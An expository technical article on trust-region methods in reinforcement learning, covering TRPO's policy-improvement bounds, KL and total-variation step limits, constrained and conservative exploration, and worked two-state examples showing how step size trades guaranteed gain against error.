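# Trust regions and conservative exploration in reinforcement learning: how the step size sets the degree of caution

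## Background: how an agent explores and what a trust region limits

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Its behaviour also produces the data it learns from, so every adjustment changes what it will try next. A trust region limits how far the agent may change its behaviour in a single update. The step size, or radius of the trust region, therefore governs both how fast the agent can improve and how far its next trials can stray from familiar behaviour.

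*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, TRPO, and used it to teach simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. A fall does no harm to a simulated robot but can damage a real one. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a four-legged robot that falls while learning to run as fast as possible and is then too damaged to try again.

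### The decision problem

A robot that is learning to walk can fall. The usual mathematical model of its situation is a Markov decision process, which has five parts. A state describes the robot's joint angles, speed and body tilt at one moment. An action is a command to the motors. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and they depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A reward scores each step, here by the robot's forward speed. A starting distribution gives the chance that a trial begins in each state.

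The policy, π, gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The policy is now usually a neural network, and learning means changing its parameters. Throughout, π is the old policy and π′ is the new one.

The return, J, is the expected sum of discounted rewards under a policy:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ is below 1, so each later reward counts a little less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 here. This sum is called the effective horizon and is roughly how many steps the agent looks ahead.

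The advantage, A(s, a), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Suppose the robot is upright and can take a short step or a long stride. Under π it takes the short step with probability 0.8 and the long stride with probability 0.2. The expected return from this state is 50 after a short step and 60 after a long stride, so the policy's average is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52. The short step has an advantage of −2 and the long stride +8. Advantages average to zero when weighted by the old policy's probabilities. A new policy improves on the old one by shifting probability towards actions with positive advantage.

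The state distribution, d, records how often a policy visits each state, discounted over time:

d(s) = (1−γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

The factor 1−γ makes the entries of d sum to one. Schulman and colleagues leave it out, so their formulas differ from later ones by that factor. For a robot that seldom loses its balance, d puts nearly all its weight on upright states, so the agent has little data about the tilted states that precede a fall.

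### Sampling from the latest policy

Policy-gradient methods, the family to which TRPO belongs, run the current policy for a while, estimate which actions did better than average, and change the parameters to make those actions more likely. OpenAI's tutorial page *Trust Region Policy Optimization* explains that the agent explores by sampling actions from the latest version of its policy. For example, a robot whose policy gives a long stride a probability of 0.2 tries one about one time in five. These methods have no separate exploration routine.

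A bad update therefore lowers the return and makes the next batch of data less useful. If an update leaves the robot falling on its first step, the next batch consists almost entirely of falls and has few examples of walking to help the policy recover.

Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, observed this trap in agents that bid in repeated auctions. A bid below the rival's wins nothing, and the most profitable bids are just above the rival's. The agents began with bids around 10 against a winning threshold of 5, so they could reach useful outcomes from the start. When an update pushed their bids below the threshold, the following batches filled with zero returns. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, a batch of zero returns produces an update of exactly zero, so learning stalls.

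An actor-critic agent, which adds a learned estimate of future reward, improved substantially in all three runs at one learning rate, then dropped to almost no reward for the rest of training. At a tenth of that rate, no run collapsed within 500 rounds, though learning was slow and a later collapse remained possible. When Kumar and colleagues capped the length of each parameter update, REINFORCE kept a high reward in every run at every setting they tried, but some actor-critic runs still collapsed. Near one collapse, the learned estimates were higher for bad bids than for good ones, and a cap on the length of a step cannot correct its direction. The mechanism is clear, but three runs per setting in a single toy auction are weak evidence of how common the failure is.

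*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) describes a more general form of this trouble as a chicken-and-egg problem. To improve safely, the agent needs accurate value estimates in the states that the new policy will visit, but it learns which states those are only after it switches. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the agent's existing data "local evidence", meaning that they describe the old policy and its surroundings. A large update may favour actions that looked good only because of noise or one lucky trial.

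Small updates keep the new policy in situations that the old data still cover, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sandhu and Parr trained an agent in a four-room maze with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method related to TRPO that also discourages large policy changes. The agent overestimated values in rarely visited areas, and its policy worsened there. Further updates then steered it away from those areas, so it rarely saw the data that would have corrected the estimates. Performance collapsed at around the 80th iteration.

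### Measuring the distance between two policies

Trust-region methods keep updates small by limiting the change in the agent's action probabilities. Limiting the change in the network's parameters, as the cap in the auction experiments did, is less reliable because a slight change in parameters can alter action probabilities drastically in one place and hardly at all in another. The theory uses two measures of the change in action probabilities.

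Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

TV(π′, π) = ½ Σₐ |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|

If the robot's new policy takes the long stride with probability 0.3 where the old one had 0.2, the distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Suppose both policies choose using the same random draw between 0 and 1. Below 0.7 both take the short step, and above 0.8 both take the long stride. They disagree only between 0.7 and 0.8, which happens one time in ten. The largest such distance over all states is the disagreement probability, α.

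Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(π′‖π) = Σₐ π′(a|s) ln[π′(a|s) / π(a|s)]

For the same pair of policies it comes to 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.028. Pinsker's inequality links the two measures: total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A cap on KL therefore also caps how often the two policies can disagree. Three possible changes to the robot's policy, all starting from a long-stride probability of 0.2, show how the measures grow:

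| New probability of a long stride | Total variation | KL(π′‖π) | Pinsker's ceiling on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0074 | 0.061 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.119 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.645 |

Doubling a small change in probability roughly quadruples the KL divergence. KL is also not a true distance, because it depends on the order of the two policies. If the new policy stopped taking short steps altogether, KL(π′‖π) would be 1.61, while KL(π‖π′) would be infinite. Schulman and colleagues put the old policy first, whereas *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) puts the new one first. The choice hardly matters for small updates. In the middle row of the table, reversing the order gives 0.026 instead of 0.028.

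### The trust-region update

The agent would like to pick the new policy with the highest return, but it cannot measure that return without running the policy. It uses a surrogate instead, a prediction of the new policy's return made from data that the old policy gathered:

L(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1−γ) × E[A(s, a)], with s drawn from d and a drawn from π′

Here both d and A belong to the old policy. The agent can reuse its recorded actions instead of sampling new ones by weighting each with the ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s). In the robot's upright state, raising the long-stride probability from 0.2 to 0.3 makes each recorded long stride count 1.5 times. The expected advantage is then 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 8 = +1.

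The surrogate leaves out one thing: the new policy will visit different states from the old one. The error from this omission shrinks faster than the step itself, which is why a limit on the step helps. In words, the trust-region update picks the policy with the best predicted return among those that stay, on average, within a KL divergence of δ from the current policy. As a formula:

maximise L(π′) over π′, subject to E[KL(π′(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))] ≤ δ, with s drawn from d

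The trust region is the set of policies that meet this condition, and δ is the step size. OpenAI's implementation sets δ to 0.01 by default. If every state changed as the robot's upright state does in the table, this limit would allow the first row and exclude the other two. But the limit applies to an average over states, so a state that accounts for 1% of d could have a KL change as large as 1 and still fit within δ = 0.01. The tilted states before a fall may be that rare.

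The idea of a trust region came from numerical optimisation. Yuan (2015), in *Recent advances in trust region algorithms*, traces it to Levenberg's method for least-squares problems and credits Moré with standardising the name. A trust region algorithm minimises a simplified model of the true function within a set radius of the current point, then adjusts the radius according to how well the model predicted the actual result. A smaller radius means less confidence in the model.

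### Cost limits and safe exploration

Nothing so far discourages the robot from falling, and the reward may even encourage it. A humanoid rewarded for forward velocity can earn some reward by falling forwards instead of taking a step (Stanford, 2026, course slides on policy gradients). A designer could subtract a penalty for each fall, but would then have to decide how many metres of progress should offset one fall.

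A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two matters apart. Alongside the reward, each step carries a cost, for instance 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise. J_C is the expected discounted sum of costs, and A_C is the advantage computed from costs. The agent must then solve:

maximise J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d_C

where d_C, the cost limit, is the highest expected cost that a policy may have. The constraint concerns an average. If a trial ends at the first fall and costs carry no discount, J_C is simply the probability of falling, and d_C = 0.05 permits a fall in one trial out of twenty.

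The constraint by itself specifies only which final policies are acceptable, so an algorithm could violate it thousands of times during training and still end with a policy that meets it. Safe exploration also requires every intermediate policy to be safe, which Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, treat as its essential difference from safe reinforcement learning in general. They add that safe exploration is needed when an agent learns on the real machine rather than entirely in an accurate simulator.

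Researchers disagree about how strict "acceptable" should be. Yang and colleagues allow no violation in any state the agent reaches. This requires the agent to start with a model that lists the possible outcomes of each action and always includes the true one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume only a signal that reports a failure once it has happened. An agent with no other information has to fail a few times to learn what failure is, so they aim to keep the probability of failure under a limit while the agent collects data. The second standard is more realistic for a robot whose falls are expensive but survivable, but it would be hard to defend for a car among pedestrians.

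The step size can help meet either standard. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, presents an algorithm that chooses each step so that no update uses more than half of the safety margin it can guarantee. Under the paper's assumptions, every policy the algorithm runs then satisfies the constraints with high probability, including the slightly altered policies it uses to gather data.

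### Two meanings of "conservative"

Work on cautious exploration uses the word "conservative" in two senses. In the older sense, which also applies to trust regions, a conservative update stays close to the current policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed conservative policy iteration, in which the agent follows the old policy with probability 1−α and, with probability α, a policy that picks the actions with the highest estimated value. The old and new policies then disagree with probability at most α.

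A trust region limits how far each update can move the agent from its current policy, so many small updates can still take it far from where it began. The robot can go from a long-stride probability of 0.2 to 0.8 in twelve updates of 0.05 each. Each update has a KL divergence below 0.01, whereas making the whole change in one update has a divergence of 0.83.

In the other sense, conservative exploration means performing near or above a fixed baseline, a policy already known to be acceptable. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require that the agent's expected total reward never fall more than a set fraction below what the baseline would have earned by that point in learning. If an engineer's hand-tuned gait would have carried the robot 100 metres by now, a 10% tolerance means the learner's expected distance must be at least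 90 metres. This condition does not limit how much the policy changes between updates, so an agent that has built up a lead over the baseline may risk some of it by trying a very different policy, which a small trust region would forbid.

A baseline condition also differs from a cost limit. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains that conservative exploration constrains the learning algorithm, while a constrained decision problem constrains the optimal policy. A robot with a strict limit on falls may end up with a slower gait than an unconstrained one, however long it trains. A baseline condition restricts what the robot may do while it learns but doesn't change the best possible gait.

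Bharadhwaj and colleagues use "conservative" in another sense, to describe a predictor trained to overestimate the chance of failure. "Pessimistic" is a clearer term for this.

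## The error term and why it vanishes as the step shrinks

The surrogate is wrong only because the new policy visits some states more or less often than the old one did. After a small policy change, those visits shift slightly, and the new policy's expected advantage over the old one in each state is also small. The error is a product of these two small quantities, so it shrinks faster than the policy change.

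### The performance difference identity

Kakade and Langford proved an exact formula for the gap between the returns of two policies:

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × E[A(s, a)], with s drawn from d′ and a drawn from π′

Here d′ is the new policy's state distribution, and A is still the old policy's advantage. The new policy's total gain over the old one is therefore the sum of its gains at each step it takes.

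The proof is short. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under the old policy, which was 52 in the robot's upright state. The advantage of an action is its reward, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one, averaged over possible next states. Now run the new policy and add up the discounted advantages along the way:

[r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γV(s₃) − V(s₂)] + …

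Each V after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving the discounted sum of rewards minus V(s₀). On average, the discounted sum is J(π′) and V(s₀) is J(π).

A new policy therefore cannot be worse than the old one if its expected advantage is zero or positive in every state, however different the two policies are. Schulman and colleagues point out that estimation errors usually leave some states where the expected advantage is negative. The new policy's performance then depends partly on how often it visits those states.

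### What the surrogate leaves out

The surrogate's predicted gain is the same formula with d in place of d′. Write Ā(s) for the new policy's expected advantage in state s, which was +1 for the robot that raised its long-stride probability from 0.2 to 0.3. Subtracting the surrogate from the true return gives the error exactly:

J(π′) − L(π′) = 1/(1−γ) × Σₛ [d′(s) − d(s)] Ā(s)

Suppose the robot spends 99% of its time upright, where Ā is +1, and 1% tilted, where Ā is −20. With γ = 0.9 the surrogate predicts a gain of 10 × (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20) = 7.9. But longer strides tilt the robot more often. If the tilted share rises to 3%, the actual gain is 10 × (0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 20) = 3.7, less than half the prediction.

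If Ā were the same in every state, the error would be zero no matter how far the visits shifted, because d and d′ both sum to one. The surrogate is wrong only when the shift moves the agent towards states where Ā is higher or lower than its average over the old data.

### Kakade and Langford's bound for mixtures

The oldest of the three standard bounds covers conservative policy iteration, which follows a second policy, g, with probability α and the old policy otherwise. The old policy's advantages average to zero over its own actions, so the mixture's expected advantage in any state is α times that of g. Let ε_g be the largest absolute expected advantage of g in any state.

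Until the agent has followed g for the first time, its states have the same distribution as under the old policy. The chance that it has followed g at least once before step t is 1 − (1−α)ᵗ. Only in those runs can the states differ, and there the expected advantage can differ by at most 2αε_g. Adding this up over all steps, with discounting, gives

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 2ε_gγα² / [(1−γ)(1−γ(1−α))]

Schulman and colleagues replaced the second bracket in the denominator with 1−γ. This makes the bound slightly weaker and easier to read:

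J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 2ε_gγα² / (1−γ)²

The policy g doesn't change as α shrinks, so ε_g stays fixed and the penalty falls with the square of α. This result assumes that the update mixes two policies, which few practical algorithms do. Changing a neural network's parameters doesn't produce a mixture of its old policy and another.

### TRPO's bound for any two policies

Schulman and colleagues extended the result to arbitrary pairs of policies. Their Theorem 1 uses the disagreement probability α and the largest absolute advantage of any single action, M:

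J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4Mγα² / (1−γ)²

The proof uses a technique called coupling. Two copies of the robot, one following each policy, start in the same state and use the same random draws for their actions and for the world's response. Whenever they are in the same state, they choose different actions with probability at most α. They stay in the same state until they first choose different actions, so the surrogate has no error up to that point.

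The chance that the two policies have disagreed before step t is at most 1 − (1−α)ᵗ, which is no more than tα. This limits how far the distribution of states can shift. The expected advantage at step t is also small, at most 2αM in any state, because actions on which both policies agree contribute nothing to the difference between them. In the robot's upright state, where α is 0.1 and the largest advantage is 8, this bound is 1.6 and the actual value is 1.

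An error at step t thus takes two disagreements: an earlier one that changes the state, and another at step t that makes the advantage differ from zero. The surrogate already accounts for the first disagreement. The probability of two is of order α², which is where the square in the theorem comes from. For each step t, the two copies' expected advantages differ by at most 4αM, and only if they have disagreed before. The total is

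Σₜ γᵗ × tα × 4αM = 4Mγα² / (1−γ)²

The effective horizon appears squared because the sum of tγᵗ is γ/(1−γ)². A longer horizon leaves more time both for a first disagreement and for its consequences.

Schulman and colleagues also give a proof that doesn't use coupling. They expand the new return in powers of the change in state-to-state transition probabilities. The first-order term is exactly the gain that the surrogate predicts, and every remaining term contains at least two factors of the change.

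### The average-divergence bound

Theorem 1 depends on the state where the policies differ most. An agent in a large or unknown environment cannot check every state, so it can't compute this α. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, replaced the maximum with an average over the states that the old policy visits. Achiam and colleagues then built their constrained algorithm on the result:

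J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 2γε / (1−γ)² × E[TV(π′, π)], with s drawn from d

Here ε is the largest absolute expected advantage of the new policy in any state, that is, the largest |Ā(s)|. The proof starts from the exact error formula. A sum of products is at most the total shift in the state distribution times the largest Ā, so the error is at most

1/(1−γ) × Σₛ |d′(s) − d(s)| × ε

The remaining step is to limit the shift. Suppose each policy chooses one action in the states that the old policy visits. The resulting distributions over next states can differ by at most twice the mean total variation. If the new policy chooses every later action in both cases, the distributions cannot move further apart, and discounting limits the lasting effect of the difference to 1/(1−γ) steps. The total shift is therefore at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the mean total variation, which gives the bound. The lecture slides *Conservative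 Policy Iteration* use a similar limit on the shift to derive the α² penalty for mixtures.

The agent can estimate this average from its own records. Using the average also better justifies TRPO, which limits the average KL divergence, although the original theory required a limit on the maximum.

The average-divergence bound implies the other two. For a mixture, ε equals αε_g and the mean total variation is at most α, so the bound becomes the simplified mixture bound. For any other pair of policies, ε is at most 2αM and the mean total variation is again at most α, which gives Theorem 1.

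### How fast the error shrinks

The average-divergence bound shrinks quadratically with the policy change, even though it contains total variation only once, because ε also depends on the new policy and shrinks with the change. If every action probability moves half as far, the mean total variation and ε both halve, so the bound falls to a quarter.

Pinsker's inequality bounds α² by half the largest KL divergence in any state, so by Theorem 1 the error is at most 2Mγ/(1−γ)² times that divergence. Schulman and colleagues use a weaker inequality, so their constant is twice as large. With either constant, the error is of order δ if the KL limit δ holds in every state.

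As the step shrinks, the predicted gain falls more slowly than the error. The surrogate is linear in the action probabilities, so halving the change in them halves the predicted gain. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so a limit of δ allows a change of order √δ and a predicted gain of order √δ. The error is of order δ, so the ratio of error to gain is of order √δ. Cutting δ by a factor of 100 reduces the gain tenfold, the error a hundredfold and their ratio tenfold. For a sufficiently small step, the error cannot cancel the gain.

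This argument needs a smoothness assumption because practical algorithms limit the average KL divergence instead of the maximum. The action probabilities must change smoothly with the policy's parameters, and a single bound on how fast they change must hold for all states. A small average KL divergence must also imply a small change in the parameters. Under these conditions, if the policy changes by order √δ in the visited states, it changes by at most order √δ in every state, including the one that determines ε. The gain is of order √δ only if the surrogate has a nonzero gradient at the current policy. If the gradient is zero, there is no first-order gain to compare with the error.

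Without such an assumption, the robot's behavior in rare tilted states could still change drastically within the limit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a ceiling on the average KL divergence, however low, does not limit the maximum.

The bounds above assume that the agent knows the advantages A exactly, but in practice it has only an estimate. Achiam's 2016 paper accounts for this by adding a penalty proportional to the estimation error times the total variation. This penalty and the predicted gain are both linear in the policy change, so shrinking the step reduces both by the same factor. A small step protects the agent from the shift in states, but if the estimates favour the wrong action, it only makes the agent get worse more slowly.

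### A two-state example

A small example shows the quadratic rate. It uses a cost, since the bounds also hold for costs with A_C in place of A. The agent starts in state 0, where action a keeps it there and action b leads to state 1. In state 1, action a returns the agent to state 0, and action b costs 1 and ends the episode. All other transitions cost 0.

The old policy always plays a, so it never leaves state 0 and its expected cost is zero. The new policy plays b with probability α in both states. In state 0 neither action has any cost advantage, because under the old policy the agent would return safely from state 1. The surrogate uses only state 0, so it predicts zero expected cost for the new policy.

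In reality the agent pays whenever it plays b twice in a row. Let x be the expected discounted cost from state 0 and y the cost from state 1. Then

x = γ[(1−α)x + αy] and y = α + (1−α)γx

Solving for x gives the true cost, which is also the surrogate's entire error:

x = γα² / [1 − γ(1−α) − γ²α(1−α)]

The largest advantage M is 1, because playing b in state 1 costs 1 more than the old policy would have paid. The new policy is also a mixture of "always a" and "always b", so all three bounds apply. With γ = 0.9 they compare as follows:

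| α | Predicted cost | True cost | Mixture bound, unsimplified | Average-divergence bound | Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.00089 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0000090 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 | 0.00036 |

In this problem, each tenfold cut in α reduces the true error roughly a hundredfold. The error itself, and not only the bounds on it, is therefore of order α², so no proof could show a faster rate for all problems.

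The constant in Theorem 1 is much larger than this example requires. At α = 0.1, the theorem allows an error of 3.6, although an episode ends as soon as the agent incurs a penalty of 1. For small α, it overstates the error by a factor of 4/(1−γ), which is 40 here and would be 400 at γ = 0.99. A factor of 2 arises because the theorem allows for advantages of both +M and −M, whereas those in state 1 are 0 and 1. Another factor of 2 comes from counting the visits that state 0 loses as well as those that state 1 gains, although only state 1 matters. The remaining factor of 10 is the effective horizon. The proof assumes that a single disagreement can change the agent's state for the whole horizon, but here the agent is usually back in state 0 one step later.

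A variation shows why the smoothness assumption matters. Suppose the new policy still plays b with probability α in state 0 but always plays b in state 1. The old policy never visits state 1, so the mean total variation is still α and the surrogate still predicts zero cost. The true cost is now 0.47 at α = 0.1, 0.083 at α = 0.01 and 0.0089 at α = 0.001. For small α, it is nearly proportional to α because the expected advantage in state 1 stays at 1 however small α becomes. The average-divergence bound still holds, but it is now linear in α.

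The original example isn't smooth either, in one respect. The old policy never plays b, so KL(π′‖π) is infinite, and a real agent would have no record of what b does. To compare error with gain, let the old policy play b with probability 0.1 in both states. Its expected cost is then 0.077, and it can improve by playing b less often:

| Cut in the probability of b | KL(π′‖π) | Predicted saving | Error | Error divided by saving |
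|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.069 | 0.013 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.00057 | 0.0137 | 0.00044 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000056 | 0.00137 | 0.0000042 | 0.0031 |

Between the last two rows, the KL divergence and the error both fall about a hundredfold, while the predicted saving and the ratio fall tenfold. The surrogate overestimates the saving in every row, but by only 0.3% in the last.

### How loose the constants are

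With the settings people use, the bounds are usually too large to guarantee anything. Schulman and colleagues trained their simulated robots with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. If the KL divergence were 0.01 in every state, Theorem 1 with Pinsker's inequality would allow an error of 198M. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, so even an M of 1 gives a bound about twice the largest possible return. Schulman and colleagues say that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small, so they treat δ as a setting to choose instead.

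The worst case can happen. Kakade and Langford state that a two-state problem can meet their unsimplified bound exactly for every α, though they don't print one. In one such problem, action a earns nothing in state 0 and keeps the agent there, while b earns 1 and moves it permanently to state 1. In state 1, a earns nothing and b loses 1. The old policy always plays a, and the new one plays b with probability α.

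The surrogate uses only state 0, where b appears to increase the return. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, it predicts a gain of 1. The actual gain is 0.053, and the difference of 0.947 equals the maximum error the bound allows. At α = 0.01, the predicted gain is 0.1 and the actual gain is 0.083, so a smaller step still reduces the error. Unlike in the earlier example, the agent cannot undo its first departure from the old policy. The bounds are loose when mistakes are easy to recover from and much tighter when they are permanent, which is also when safety matters most.

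A similar construction shows that the 4 in Theorem 1 is necessary. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem with a 2 instead, which is too small when M is the largest advantage of a single action. If the new policy moves probability α from an action with advantage −M to one with advantage +M, its expected advantage is 2αM instead of αM, and the same one-way trap produces twice the error.

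The horizon increases the constants the most, and this has become a larger problem as people apply these methods to language models. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training usually gives one reward for the finished text and uses no discounting, so the number of tokens, T, serves as the effective horizon. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives bounds for both settings, and in each the constant grows with the square of the horizon.

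Li, Liu and colleagues calculate the error bounds for a text of 4,096 tokens with a reward between 0 and 1. If the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 at every token, the classical bound is 1,677. Much of the excess arises because this bound uses tα as the chance of an earlier disagreement, and tα exceeds 1 after about 140 tokens. Capping the chance at 1 lowers the bound to 114. If the divergence over the whole text also totals only 0.01, another of their bounds gives 8.2, which is about 200 times smaller than the classical figure but still too large to guarantee anything. The per-token and total divergences would both have to fall about eightfold to bring it down to 1.

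Qi and colleagues prove two bounds on the error for rewards no larger than 1 in size. The error is at most 2T(T−1)α², and also at most four times the expected sum of total variation over the tokens. If the total variation is α at every token, the quadratic bound is smaller only while (T−1)α is below 2, which for 4,096 tokens means an α below about 0.0005. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) also finds that the quadratic bound is tighter for small changes and the linear one for large changes or long horizons, in this case for flow matching models, which generate an output through a series of small steps. A linear bound is not enough to prove that the error vanishes relative to the gain, but it can give the better guarantee at practical step sizes.

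The classical bounds break down as γ approaches 1. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that at γ = 1 the trust region guaranteed by the theory contains only the old policy, so no update is allowed. They add that a useful limit on the step may still exist, because their result rules out only the radius derived from the discounted analysis. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) supports this with a bound that varies continuously with γ. As γ tends to 1, it approaches a bound on the average reward per step instead of growing without limit.

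## How much improvement a given step size allows

The error bounds let an agent choose the step with the largest guaranteed improvement. A very small step gains little, and the possible error of a large one exceeds its gain, so the best step falls in between. An agent that always takes this step never gets worse. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, treat such steady improvement as a form of safe exploration. If the reward reflects every danger and the first policy is safe, every later policy is safe too.

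### The best step and its guaranteed gain

Take conservative policy iteration's mixture of the old policy and a candidate policy g, which has weight α. Let Ā be the candidate's expected advantage averaged over the states that the old policy visits. As before, ε_g is its largest absolute expected advantage in any state. The simplified mixture bound then says that the return rises by at least

αĀ/(1−γ) − 2ε_gγα²/(1−γ)²

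The predicted gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty grows with its square, so the guarantee first rises and then falls. It peaks where the two slopes are equal, at Ā/(1−γ) = 4ε_gγα/(1−γ)². Solving for α gives

best α = Ā(1−γ)/(4γε_g), guaranteed gain = Ā²/(8γε_g)

The penalty cancels exactly half of the predicted gain at this step size and all of it at twice this size. With larger steps, the return may still rise, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

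With γ = 0.99, Ā = 0.1 and ε_g = 1, the best α is about 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is about 0.0013. The agent would follow the candidate for about one action in 4,000. The surrogate predicts a gain of 10 for a complete switch, nearly 8,000 times the guarantee. For the robot, this step toward a candidate that always takes the long stride would raise the probability of that stride from 0.2 to 0.2002. The KL divergence of that change is about 0.00000013, far below TRPO's usual limit of 0.01.

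The steps are so small partly because of the horizon, since a factor of 1−γ makes them 100 times smaller here. The step size also depends on the ratio of Ā to ε_g, so if a candidate gains a little on average but could lose a lot in one rare state, the bound allows only a small step towards it.

The agent also seldom knows ε_g, so it has to use the largest possible value. With rewards between 0 and 1, that value is the effective horizon, as Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Policy Iteration*. Setting ε_g to 100 instead of 1 in the example cuts both the step and the gain by another factor of 100.

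The bound also has to cover problems in which mistakes are permanent. In the earlier one-way trap, action b earns 1 the first time it is played and loses 1 every time after that. For a candidate that always plays b, the best guaranteed α is 0.028 at γ = 0.9. That step actually gains 0.167, and no mixture gains more than 0.191. The caution is justified here because any α above 0.111 lowers the return.

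In the two-state cost problem, by contrast, the agent incurs a cost only if it plays b twice in a row. Suppose the old policy plays b 10% of the time and the candidate never does. Switching completely would remove the whole expected cost of 0.077, but the formula recommends an α of 0.004, which removes less than 1% of it. An agent that cannot tell which of these two problems it faces has to act as if every mistake were permanent.

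### Conservative policy iteration as an algorithm

Kakade and Langford built a complete algorithm around this step. It needs a way to restart trials in states drawn from a chosen distribution. It also needs a policy chooser, usually a learned model of the advantages, that returns a candidate whose mean advantage is within a tolerance τ of the best possible. They multiply all values by 1−γ, so that neither returns nor advantages can exceed the largest reward, R. The algorithm repeats four steps:

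1. Obtain a candidate g from the policy chooser.
2. Run enough trials to estimate g's mean advantage to within τ/3.
3. If the estimate is below 2τ/3, stop and keep the current policy.
4. Otherwise, subtract τ/3 from the estimate to allow for error, multiply the result by (1−γ)/(4R) to get α, and mix g into the current policy with that weight.

If the estimated mean advantage is at least 2τ/3, the true mean advantage is at least τ/3, so each update improves the return by at least τ²/(72R). Because the return cannot exceed R, the algorithm runs for at most 72R²/τ² rounds. With R = 1, that is 7,200 rounds for a tolerance of 0.1 and 720,000 for a tolerance of 0.01. These bounds hold with a probability that the user sets in advance, and a higher probability requires more trials per round.

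The algorithm stops when it can no longer distinguish the remaining improvement from noise. At that point, no policy has a mean advantage of 2τ or more over the current one, though that policy may not be optimal. How far the final policy is from the best one also depends on whether the restarts cover the states that the best policy visits.

To estimate the mean advantage, the agent picks a random point in a trial, takes an action chosen uniformly from those available, and then resumes its current policy. The guarantee covers the return of each policy in the sequence but not these random test actions, any of which could make a physical robot fall.

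Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, calls the guaranteed step "very conservative" and the resulting algorithm very slow. With γ = 0.99, rewards no larger than 1 and a tolerance of 1 on a scale where values reach 100, the bound is about 713,000 rounds for conservative policy iteration and 461 for a method that switches completely to each new candidate. A fixed α of 0.1 needs about 4,600 rounds and, according to Scherrer, works well in practice.

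The slow method improves the policy with every update, and its guarantee for the final policy can be meaningful in problems where the corresponding guarantee for complete switches is infinitely loose. A fixed α of 0.1 is small enough to prevent many failures, but Scherrer doesn't prove that every update with it improves the policy.

### Safe Policy Iteration

Much of the slowness comes from using worst-case constants where the agent could measure the actual quantities. Metelli and colleagues replace them with two properties of the candidate. Let D be the mean total variation between the candidate and the current policy in visited states. Let S be the gap between the candidate's highest and lowest expected advantage across all states. Their best step and guaranteed gain are then

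best α = Ā(1−γ)/(2γDS), guaranteed gain = Ā²/(4γDS)

If the candidate disagrees with the current policy everywhere and its advantages range from −ε_g to +ε_g, then D = 1 and S = 2ε_g, and the formulas reduce to the earlier ones. Otherwise the step is larger. Suppose the candidate from the numerical example differs from the current policy in only a tenth of the visited states, gaining 1 there and nothing elsewhere. The mean advantage is still 0.1, but α rises to 0.005 and the guaranteed gain to 0.025, both 20 times as large as before.

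The new formula allows a larger step only where that is safe. In the one-way trap, D is 1 and S is 2, so α stays at 0.028. In the cost problem, where mistakes are easy to undo, α rises from 0.004 to 0.088.

If the formula gives a value above 1, the agent switches completely to the candidate policy. This can happen near the end of learning, when the current policy resembles the candidate and both D and S are small. Metelli and colleagues prove that their method reaches the optimal policy in a finite number of updates if that policy is unique and every policy visits every state. Conservative policy iteration always keeps α below 1, so it only approaches the optimum.

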